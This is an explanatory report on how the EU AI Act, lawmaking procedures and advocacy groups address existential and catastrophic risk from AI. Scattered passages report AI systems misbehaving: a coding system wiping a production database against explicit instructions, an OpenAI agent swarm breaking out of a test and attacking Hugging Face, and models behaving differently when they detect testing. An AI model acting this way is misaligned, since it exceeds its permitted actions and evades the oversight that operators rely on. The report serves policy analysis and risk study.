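# How Europe responds to existential risk from AI: advocacy groups, the EU AI Act and government action

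## Existential risk and how the European Union makes law on AI

Some researchers and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could one day cause human extinction, or leave people permanently unable to steer their own future. In Europe, much of the effort to act on that belief goes into the law of the European Union (EU), a bloc of 27 countries. The EU's main AI law is the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe it as the world's first comprehensive AI law. The Act has no category called existential risk, but its rules for the most capable AI models cover some of the dangers that worry these researchers and campaigners.

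### Four terms for the danger

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*). The second half of the definition includes futures that people survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Philosophers still disagree about the exact definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to count a loss of potential or a loss of expected value (the worth of each possible future, weighted by its probability), and whether to judge by the prospects beforehand or by what actually followed.

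A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity as a whole. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. Catastrophic and existential risks therefore differ largely in whether the harm is permanent. This difference matters to people who think about the very long term because, as Bostrom (2013) wrote in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, even a small cut in existential risk is worth an enormous amount on many theories of value. Legislators can support rules against engineered pandemics without accepting this argument.

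Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can lead to harm of almost any size. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing company Apollo Research, give a small example: a coding system wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how developers can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the database case arguably fits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The database case doesn't meet that definition, because people regained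 control easily.

To show how widely scenarios of AI escaping control vary, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for descriptions of them. They found 40 that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The other eight included two pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war. Stix and colleagues then sorted events into three bands: "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily and which costs less than about $1.4 billion; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can still contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and total. The bands are useful for separating events as different as a deleted database and human extinction. The numbers behind them are weaker, because they use the same dollar estimate for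 both how bad an event is and how hard it is to stop, and because they rest on only a dozen scenarios, most of them imagined.

The Safety Report sets out three conditions for severe cases of loss of control. A system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must tend to use them to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. On evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, with the length of task that AI agents could handle alone doubling about every seven months. The report distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people lose control by handing over too many decisions to AI.

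Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system that outdid the best scientists, programmers, lawyers and military planners at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not. Only some of the definitions of loss of control that Stix and colleagues collected involve superintelligence, though people often treat the two as one subject. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition, for example, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A ban on superintelligence and a duty to guard against loss of control would therefore apply to different systems, and perhaps at different times.

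### Who makes EU law

Three institutions make most EU laws through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, which the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about* compares to a government, writes the proposal. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each amend it. The proposal becomes law only if [both adopt an identical text](#) (Del Monte, 2025, *Understanding trilogue*, European Parliamentary Research Service).

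The European Council, despite its similar name, is a separate body made up of the countries' presidents and prime ministers. It does not pass laws, but it agrees the political priorities that guide what the Commission proposes.

The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes how a proposal becomes law. The Commission sends its proposal to the Parliament and the Council at the same time. Specialised committees prepare the Parliament's position. In the Council, a working party of national experts examines the technical points, and Coreper, a committee of the member states' ambassadors, handles the sensitive ones. This first reading has no time limit. If the Parliament and the Council still disagree, a second reading gives each of them three months, or four at most. If they disagree after that, a conciliation committee tries to agree on a joint text. More than 85% of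 laws pass at the first reading or at the start of the second.

They pass that early because most of the bargaining happens in trilogues, informal negotiations between small teams from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Trilogues can take place at any stage. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments. The Parliament and the Council must then formally approve whatever the negotiators agree.

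The time the EU takes to make AI law varies a great deal. The AI Act took more than three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the Act's signature on 13 June 2024, the date recorded in EUR-Lex, the official database of EU law. The Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the Act, took eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The next day, the Commission opened a consultation, which the law firm CMS describes in *EU AI Act Developments* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

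### Where an outsider can have influence

Outsiders have no vote in this process, but those with a good argument or a good contact can affect the result at several points.

The earliest chance to influence an EU law comes before a proposal exists. Only the Commission can propose most laws, so an idea it leaves out starts at a disadvantage. The Parliament, the Council or a citizens' initiative (a formal petition to the Commission) can ask for a proposal. The Commission may refuse, but it must explain why. Advocacy groups can also work through national leaders, who set priorities in the European Council.

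Once a law has been proposed, the Parliament's committees are the natural target for advocacy groups, because committee members draft amendments. Groups reach the Council through national governments, since a ministry that is persuaded of a point can have its expert raise it in the working party. Trilogues are harder to influence because outsiders do not attend, and an idea that appears in neither the Parliament's nor the Council's position has little chance of entering the final text.

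Organisations can still influence the rules after the Act is adopted. This matters a lot for the most capable AI models, because the Act leaves much of the detail on them to the Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in drafting the Code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The Commission also consults on the guidelines that explain how it interprets the law. Its consultation on transparency duties opened on 8 May 2026 and ran for less than four weeks, which favours organisations with staff ready to respond.

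The Commission can change some parts of the Act without a new law. It may revise the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year, and the amount of computing above which the law presumes a model poses systemic risk. Such a change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates these terms. An outsider therefore has to convince far fewer people to change the threshold than to change the law.

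### The AI Act in outline

The Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately. A model is the trained core, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. A system is a working product that combines a model with other parts, such as the user interface in the ChatGPT application. Most of the Act concerns systems, which it sorts by how risky their uses are.

The highest risk level covers uses that the EU bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

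The next category is high-risk uses. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, such as software that sorts job applications or decides on credit. Annex I lists existing product safety laws, and AI that serves a safety purpose in products covered by those laws can also be high-risk. Companies that offer high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, check the quality of their data, arrange for human oversight and register the system in an EU database.

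The Act also sets lighter duties on transparency. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made it. All other AI systems are free of obligations, and the Commission expected about 85% of systems to be in this group when it drafted the Act.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every provider (the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market) must document the model and have a copyright policy, though the requirements are lighter for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that such models could cause across the Union.

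The parts of the Act start to apply at different times. These are the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and in the amending regulation of 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; definitions; measures on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins, including for general-purpose models |
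| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; deadline for older content generators to make their output detectable as AI-made |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |
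| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The amendment postponed the Annex III rules by sixteen months and the Annex I rules by a year. The EU said this was because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, so the rules most relevant to existential risk are already in force, while those for recruitment software are still a year away.

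### Why existential risk falls under the rules for models

The high-risk rules classify AI systems by their intended purpose. Recruitment software is covered because hiring is on the list of high-risk uses. Escape from human control would make little sense on such a list, because no company would offer a product for that purpose. The concern is what a model can do and tends to do, whichever product it is in, and the same model may power both a homework helper and an agent with access to a company's servers.

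The model chapter suits that worry better because its rules apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later uses it for. As examples of systemic risk, the Commission cites models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models. Developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation. The Commission notes in its preliminary guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can also affect whether it is classed as a systemic risk.

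The fit is imperfect because two of the Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control, capabilities and tendencies, belong to the model, while the third, the setting in which people deploy it, belongs to the system. The high-risk rules have some bearing on that setting, for instance by covering safety components in critical infrastructure. But since the 2026 amendment, software intended solely for efficiency or automation does not count as having a safety function, even if it runs inside a regulated product.

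The Safety Report and EU law use the term "systemic risk" differently. The Safety Report uses it for the broad social effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs, and lists loss of control under malfunctions. In EU law, loss of control is a leading example of a systemic risk.

### Why most of the companies are American or Chinese

According to the Commission, only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk. The main reason is cost. The Commission cites a 2024 estimate that training a model large enough for the strictest rules costs tens of millions of euros. The Safety Report finds that building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, along with large amounts of data, scarce specialists and computing power on a scale few firms can secure.

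Few European companies have spent at that level. The Safety Report lists twelve language systems as examples of general-purpose AI. Five come from Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu) and three from American ones (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). The EU has one, from the French company Mistral, and the remaining three are Canadian, South Korean and Swiss. The list is illustrative, and not every model on it necessarily counts as a systemic risk. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also gives models by OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of those covered.

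The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A company that builds its model into its own product and offers that product in the EU generally counts as placing the model on the market. The EU's power over foreign companies therefore depends on their wanting to sell to Europeans. It has much less influence over where they train their models, or over the governments that supervise them at home.

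## The advocacy groups and what they ask for

At least nine organisations try to persuade European policymakers to act on catastrophic or existential risk from AI. Most are small non-profits, and they disagree about the remedy. Some want the EU to enforce the AI Act strictly and to check what companies tell it. Others want limits that no developer may cross, a pause in training the most powerful models, or a treaty that bans superintelligence. One wants Europe to build a large AI laboratory of its own.

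### Strict enforcement and independent checks

The groups that work most closely with the EU institutions spend much of their time on existing law. The Future Society has advised governments since 2014, according to Idealist's *The Future Society*, a profile on a non-profit jobs website. It works from the United States and Europe, and its stated mission in The Future Society's *Press Room* is to "align AI through better governance". Its staff write policy memos, hold roundtables and talk to officials. Four people shared its EU work in 2024, the equivalent of two full-time posts, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of the group's entry in the EU Transparency Register. The register is a public database in which organisations that lobby the EU describe themselves.

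Pour Demain is a think tank with teams in Brussels and Switzerland. Jimmy Farrell, one of its leads on EU policy, previously worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's internal market committee, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell*. In Pour Demain Europe's job notice *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety* (2026), the group takes credit for shaping the Code of Practice's rules on serious incidents and on access for outside evaluators, and for contributing to a hiring round for more than 40 posts at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A job notice is likely to flatter the employer, and many others took part in drafting the Code, so it is hard to tell how much of this Pour Demain caused. One of its current projects is "glass-box" evaluation, which would give outside testers more than the black-box access they often have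 now, where they can only send a model prompts and read its answers.

SaferAI, a French group that started in 2023, works on risk management, the procedures by which a company identifies, measures and limits the dangers of its models. It publishes ratings of how well the leading AI companies do this. Its founder, Siméon Campos, is also a technical expert at CEN-CENELEC, which writes European standards, according to his profile on the OECD's website. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, Campos said that nobody can ask companies to change their practices overnight, and predicted that the code would have significant effects by mid-2026.

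The best known of the nine is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which began in 2014 and is based in California. It had 29 staff in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. FLI also supplies much of the information people use to follow the AI Act. The German parliament's lobby register lists artificialintelligenceact.eu as one of FLI's websites (Bundestag, *Future of Life Institute*, 2026), and FLI sends out a newsletter on the Act every two weeks.

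The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) requests to the Commission can be very technical. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November, supported the draft's time limits for bringing cases and asked for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information, which could matter for whistleblowers. FLI's public campaigns are far more ambitious. In 2023 it published an open letter, signed by more than 33,000 people, calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

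The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) made the fullest recent case for enforcement in an open letter to the European Council. According to the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the Commission to follow up its questions to AI companies with every power it has, from evaluating models to fining their providers and taking models off the market. They also want it to be able to verify what providers report, such as how much computing they used and how their models scored in tests, because the most demanding duties now depend on the companies' own declarations. The groups also ask the EU to back a Technology Stability Board, an international body that Canada has proposed.

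### Red lines and approval before release

CeSIA's main international campaign is for red lines, which are limits that no developer may cross, whatever safeguards it offers. EffiSciences, a French organisation that runs courses on responsible AI, set up CeSIA in Paris in May 2024. *Announcing CeSIA* put the staff at eight. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, now leads a team of seven, according to his CV (Segerie, 2026).

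CeSIA's general aim, stated in *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026), is "to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones". It wants precise risk thresholds, evaluations that don't depend on the goodwill of AI companies, and disclosure required by law. CeSIA also campaigns beyond Europe through its Global Call for AI Red Lines, which 12 Nobel laureates signed. The text, *Red lines*, urges governments to reach an international agreement on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026, now less than a month away. The campaign has run on little money. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where charities raise grants, CeSIA asked for $150,000 for the first half of 2026 and estimated that the full year would cost about $400,000.

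Approval before release would be a different kind of rule, requiring a developer to convince a regulator that a model was safe before selling it, much as a drug company does with a new medicine. CeSIA's programme comes close to proposing this, because a binding threshold is of little use unless somebody independent checks whether a model has crossed it, and the natural time to check is before release.

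CeSIA also works for the regulator it lobbies. It belongs to a consortium that will evaluate harmful manipulation by AI models for the AI Office from 2026 to 2028. The contract should help CeSIA better understand how enforcement works, but it also gives the group a reason to stay on good terms with the Office.

### A European laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to build advanced AI as well as regulate it. It is a Dutch foundation with a sister association in Brussels, and its first governance plan dates from 2021. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025, which makes it larger than FLI. Only some of them work on AI, while the others cover biotechnology, neurotechnology and proposals to cool the planet.

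The Centre for Future Generations' main demand on AI is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) describes an international institute that could lead potentially dangerous research on the most advanced AI, under democratic oversight. The Centre credits its January 2025 blueprint with helping to move the idea to the top of the EU agenda. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had raised the idea in 2024, so the blueprint added detail to a proposal she already backed.

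The Centre for Future Generations' other requests are closer to industrial policy. Its *AI preparedness* recommends special zones where companies could quickly get permits for data centres, since Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power. It also recommends AI-based cyber defence for critical infrastructure and more money for basic safety research. The Centre runs a tracker of how the EU applies and enforces its digital laws, including the AI Act.

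### A pause or a ban

PauseAI Global wants the training of the most powerful AI systems to stop until developers can show that the systems are safe. It became a Dutch foundation on 13 February 2024. According to its *Legal Information*, it relies on public protests and on volunteers, whom it trains as advocates. It also plans to give small grants to volunteers who want to organise events. Its three board members are unpaid.

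Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that has tried since 2021 to inform the public about the risk of human extinction. The Observatory proposes a conditional treaty, under which states would commit in advance to halt the most dangerous AI training once government AI safety institutes judged that loss of control was close. Governments that doubt the danger might find this easier to sign than an immediate pause, because it would not restrict training if the danger never came. The treaty would also depend heavily on the institutes recognising the danger in time.

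ControlAI asks for the most sweeping measures. It wants national laws that prohibit developing superintelligence, and international agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation agreements. The group grew out of Conjecture, a London AI company, in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. It drafts bills, makes videos and produces news coverage, according to its *About Us* page, but its main method is to meet legislators one by one. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that fewer than 15 people had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026.

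Most of that work has taken place outside the EU. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a British campaign led by Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords. In March, ControlAI had one employee in Germany and planned to open in every other G7 country. Adding France and Italy would give it a presence in the EU's three largest economies. In September, Miotti repeated the demand for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

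### Where the demands conflict

Enforcing the AI Act and banning superintelligence are compatible in principle, since they apply to different systems. The tension between the groups is mostly over tactics. Pour Demain, in a job notice, seeks people who can turn safety questions into "politically viable" proposals, while ControlAI says it informs lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words". An official who hears from both may conclude that Pour Demain is hiding its real views or that ControlAI is exaggerating.

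The Centre for Future Generations conflicts more directly with the groups that want a halt. Its CERN for AI would do frontier research, which PauseAI's pause would presumably stop. ControlAI's ban might allow such a laboratory if it stayed below superintelligence, but the two sides would then have to agree on where superintelligence begins. They also differ on how much restriction is desirable. The Centre says one advantage of making AI models harder to misuse is that it "reduces pressure for restrictive governance", while ControlAI aims to increase that pressure.

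A survey that CeSIA commissioned from the pollster OpinionWay found that 42% of French people wanted to pause AI development or slow it significantly, and that 8% wanted to speed it up. CeSIA uses the result to argue that institutions lag behind the public. But the survey provides little evidence of public support for red lines or outside evaluation, which are CeSIA's main demands.

Some groups still sign each other's texts. FLI lists *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, among its projects. ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed it, as did American organisations as varied as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The roughly forty logos at the top of the declaration's website do not include those of The Future Society, Pour Demain, CeSIA, SaferAI or the Centre for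 Future Generations.

The signatures suggest two loose clusters. ControlAI and PauseAI join broad public coalitions, while The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA write together to EU leaders about enforcement. FLI has ties to both, since it also funds The Future Society. The signatures are limited evidence, though, because organisations often endorse a general statement without adopting one another's programmes, and a group may be missing from a list only because nobody asked it to sign.

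### What the groups spend and what the register shows

The groups' finances vary by a factor of more than fifty. The figures below come from different years and measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Group | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | $21.3 million revenue, $17.4 million spending | Longterm Wiki |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | €5.58 million income, €7.28 million spending | Centre for Future Generations |
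| The Future Society | 2023 | €1.99 million budget | LobbyFacts |
| ControlAI | 2025–26 | £1 million fundraising goal | Longterm Wiki |
| CeSIA | First year, from May 2024 | $338,000 planned budget | Manifund |

These sums pay for much more than lobbying in Brussels. FLI makes grants and campaigns in the United States. The Centre for Future Generations also pays for its three other programmes, and it covered its 2025 shortfall from reserves.

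The Transparency Register was supposed to make such comparisons easier. Kergueno (2026) explains in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, that the register lets the public see who wants to influence EU decisions, whose interests they represent and how much they spend. More than 17,000 organisations have signed up. But since September 2021, organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have had to declare only their total budget and main contributors, not a lobbying budget. The Future Society, which plainly lobbies, therefore reports no lobbying costs.

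FLI voluntarily states in the register that it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, which covers staff salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports that large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Meta, declare €73 million a year. That is more than 160 times what FLI spent, and more than the financial sector's €66.7 million.

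The comparison is rough, because the technology companies also lobby on competition, privacy, advertising and much else. Only part of their €73 million concerns AI, and an even smaller part concerns the most capable models. The total also leaves out smaller spenders, because the campaigners who calculated it counted only the 173 companies and trade associations, across all industries, that declare at least €1 million a year. FLI would fall below that threshold. Even if FLI, the Centre for Future Generations and The Future Society spent their entire budgets on lobbying the EU, they would spend only about a third of what the technology companies declare.

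The register has other gaps. The published record covers only meetings with commissioners, their personal staff and the Commission's directors-general, so a long conversation with a mid-level official at the AI Office may not appear in it. LobbyFacts lists seven recorded meetings for The Future Society, but two were on the same day, with the same official and on the same subject, and may be one meeting listed twice. The EU register also does not cover lobbying of national parliaments, and ControlAI's meetings with German legislators fall under Germany's rules instead.

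### The dispute over donors

Critics object that a few rich donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of this network. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members prioritise preventing human extinction. The critics suspect that these donors have used their money to draw attention to a remote danger and away from harms that people suffer now. NEWS.am, an Armenian news site, summarised a Politico article that called FLI a lobbying group backed by Elon Musk and linked to a "controversial ideology" popular among technology billionaires. Some people in Brussels worried that the group would distract lawmakers from more pressing problems.

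The accounts partly support the charge. Five donors gave The Future Society €1.92 million in 2023, about 96% of its budget. One of them, FLI, gave €365,000. Much of FLI's own wealth comes from a 2021 donation worth $665.8 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation supports both The Future Society and the Centre for Future Generations. It manages money for many separate donors, so its name does not show who chose to make a grant.

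Some of the links to effective altruism are personal. EffiSciences set up CeSIA, and Siméon Campos co-founded EffiSciences before starting SaferAI. The head of operations in CeSIA's founding team had co-founded the French effective altruism association. The supporters listed by the Centre for Future Generations include an AI safety fund and the American branch of Giving What We Can, which grew out of the same movement. The centre's initial money, however, came from the Tanka Foundation and the Dreamery Foundation, through which its co-founder Steven Schuurman gives to causes in Europe.

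The groups answer that they choose their own positions. The Future Society states in the register that it represents only its own interests. The Centre for Future Generations says in *Our funding* that it accepts no money from political parties and no primary funding from companies or governments. In its policy plan, it says that it would "ultimately like" no single donor to supply most of its income but that this may take time, which suggests that one donor still does.

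FLI's record in Brussels also makes it hard to portray the group as a front for the technology industry. Politico reported that Google and Microsoft lost arguments to FLI over the AI Act, and that most people agreed FLI had been effective. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by the conservative Capital Research Center, reports a subtler complaint from critics, who think FLI's proposed limits on open-source models would protect the largest companies by making it harder for start-ups to compete. A rule can have that effect even if those companies opposed it.

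Groups that share a donor don't always ask for the same things. The same Californian foundation supports The Future Society, which asks for enforcement, and the Centre for Future Generations, which asks for a laboratory. Donors may still influence the network less visibly, by deciding which groups can afford to open an office in Brussels. Outsiders can examine that question for The Future Society and the Centre, which name their funders, but not for every group. Adam Gleave, a grantmaker who chose to fund SaferAI, reported on Manifund that the group could not publish a detailed list of its funders and had said only that they were institutions and individuals from "the wider AI safety space". Longterm Wiki found no major funders that ControlAI had disclosed.

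## The arguments put to EU policymakers, and the replies

The groups and their allies put five main arguments to EU officials and legislators, about loss of control, the warnings of experts, precaution, the size of the European market and the interests of European companies. All five have drawn objections, some from people who also want stricter rules.

### Loss of control

Campaigners' most important argument is that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build or sell it. They give three reasons: AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, nobody has a method that reliably makes them do what people want, and a system that is capable enough and doesn't obey could do irreversible harm.

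WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), an online petition to the Commission, the Parliament and the member states, calls for companies to prove that their most powerful systems are "safe-by-design before they can build or release them". In February 2026 Stuart Russell told members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in Brussels, "We are on a trajectory towards a loss of control." He added that the race to build superintelligence might go down as the "biggest moral failure of government" ever, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

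Much of the evidence for the first two claims now comes from the developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evan Hubinger, who runs an Anthropic team that stress-tests whether models behave as intended, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence do so. *Alerta CpC* (2026), in which the Portuguese cybersecurity group Iniciativa CpC announces a petition to the European Parliament, quotes him at length.

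One objection is that AI agents have done little damage so far. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that it cost little. He replies that the agents' weakness limited the harm, and that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could be catastrophic. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timing is one person's guess. His reasoning is sound if the bad behaviour persists as models improve, but developers may find ways to train it out.

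A duty to prove safety is harder to defend than the claims behind it. No test can show that a general-purpose model will behave well in every situation, so the duty, taken literally, amounts to a ban on the most capable models. Some campaigners would welcome that, while others want something closer to medicines law, under which regulators approve a drug on trial evidence and accept that it may still harm some patients. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, asked for mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, with international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such testing is feasible but less informative than a drug trial, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave differently.

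The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, accepts the danger but doubts that testing models individually is the right remedy. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages through shared infrastructure, and no single model accounted for what they did together. Fortunato compares the AI Act to the financial rules before the 2008 crisis, under which supervisors examined each bank but missed the danger in the system as a whole. Fortunato argues that people lose control gradually, by handing one task after another to AI agents, each time for a good reason, until they are only formally in charge. A model could pass every test before release and still contribute to this loss of control.

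### Warnings from experts and developers

The second argument is that if the people who understand the technology best think it is dangerous, lawmakers should act on their judgement. This appeal to authority is reasonable in a field where few legislators can judge the science themselves.

The argument that AI poses an existential risk reached EU politics in 2023. In March, FLI's open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In April, 12 MEPs working on the AI Act called on von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to hold a summit on controlling very powerful AI, according to The Express Tribune's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). In May, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a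 global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and von der Leyen quoted it in a speech that September.

The warnings of 2026 are more specific. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) reported that employees of AI companies had petitioned the US government in July to help slow the industry down. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was right about the danger, though he thought Anthropic was doing its best. A few days later, Amodei published an essay calling for "pacing the frontier", which means limiting how fast the most capable models advance so that safety work can keep up. Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown*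 (2026) told European readers that the industry's biggest names were demanding safeguards. WeMove Europe had already used this kind of testimony in August, urging politicians to listen to people who "know this technology inside out".

Critics reply that these witnesses have a commercial interest. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, believes that Amodei is sincere (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the commercial race, and Karpf thinks that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. Amodei's first proposal is that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with the same access as an employee, which he compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them, and that evaluators paid far less than the staff around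 them will sooner or later apply for jobs at the company. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

This conflict of interest is a strong reason not to let companies write or police the rules, but a weaker reason to ignore the warnings. Coxon had just given up his job, and Karpf himself wants tougher enforcement by government. In the European Parliament, the German Green Alexandra Geese drew the same conclusion when she said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", a reference to Amodei's essay. Advocates of the AI Act can use the conflict of interest as an argument for binding law over company promises.

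Another charge of self-interest concerns open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download and adapt. Some in the open-source community suspect the big laboratories of spreading alarm so that governments will restrict open models and leave the laboratories with a monopoly. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, takes a similar view. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) argues that the "existential risk" narrative serves to justify locking down the most advanced models, which limits competition and makes independent audits harder. Regulators could solve the audit problem without open release by giving outside testers the deep access that Pour Demain proposes. The competition problem would remain, because this access would not help start-ups that want to build on an open model.

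The experts also disagree with one another. Amodei signed the extinction statement but thinks that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reports that more than 200 scientists and scholars asked von der Leyen in 2025 to retract statements about human-level AI and superintelligence that they called unscientific. Policymakers who want to defer to experts therefore need to decide which ones to follow, and on which subjects. People who build AI models are well placed to describe what the models do today, but their work gives them no special skill in forecasting how governments and societies will respond.

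### Precaution when the science is unsettled

Under the precautionary principle, EU authorities can restrict something before scientists have fully established that it is dangerous. The EU's treaties base environmental policy on this principle, and the courts have extended it to public health and safety. In February 2000, the Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, consistent with EU measures in similar cases, and revised when new evidence arrives. They should also take account of the costs of acting and of not acting. The Commission noted that the law can require producers to prove that a product is safe, as it already did for medicines and pesticides.

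In 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth, because resistant bacteria might pass to people. The EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk, and the drug's manufacturer, Pfizer, challenged the ban in court. The judges upheld it in 2002 even though the science was incomplete. They also ruled that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and that the available data must adequately support the concern.

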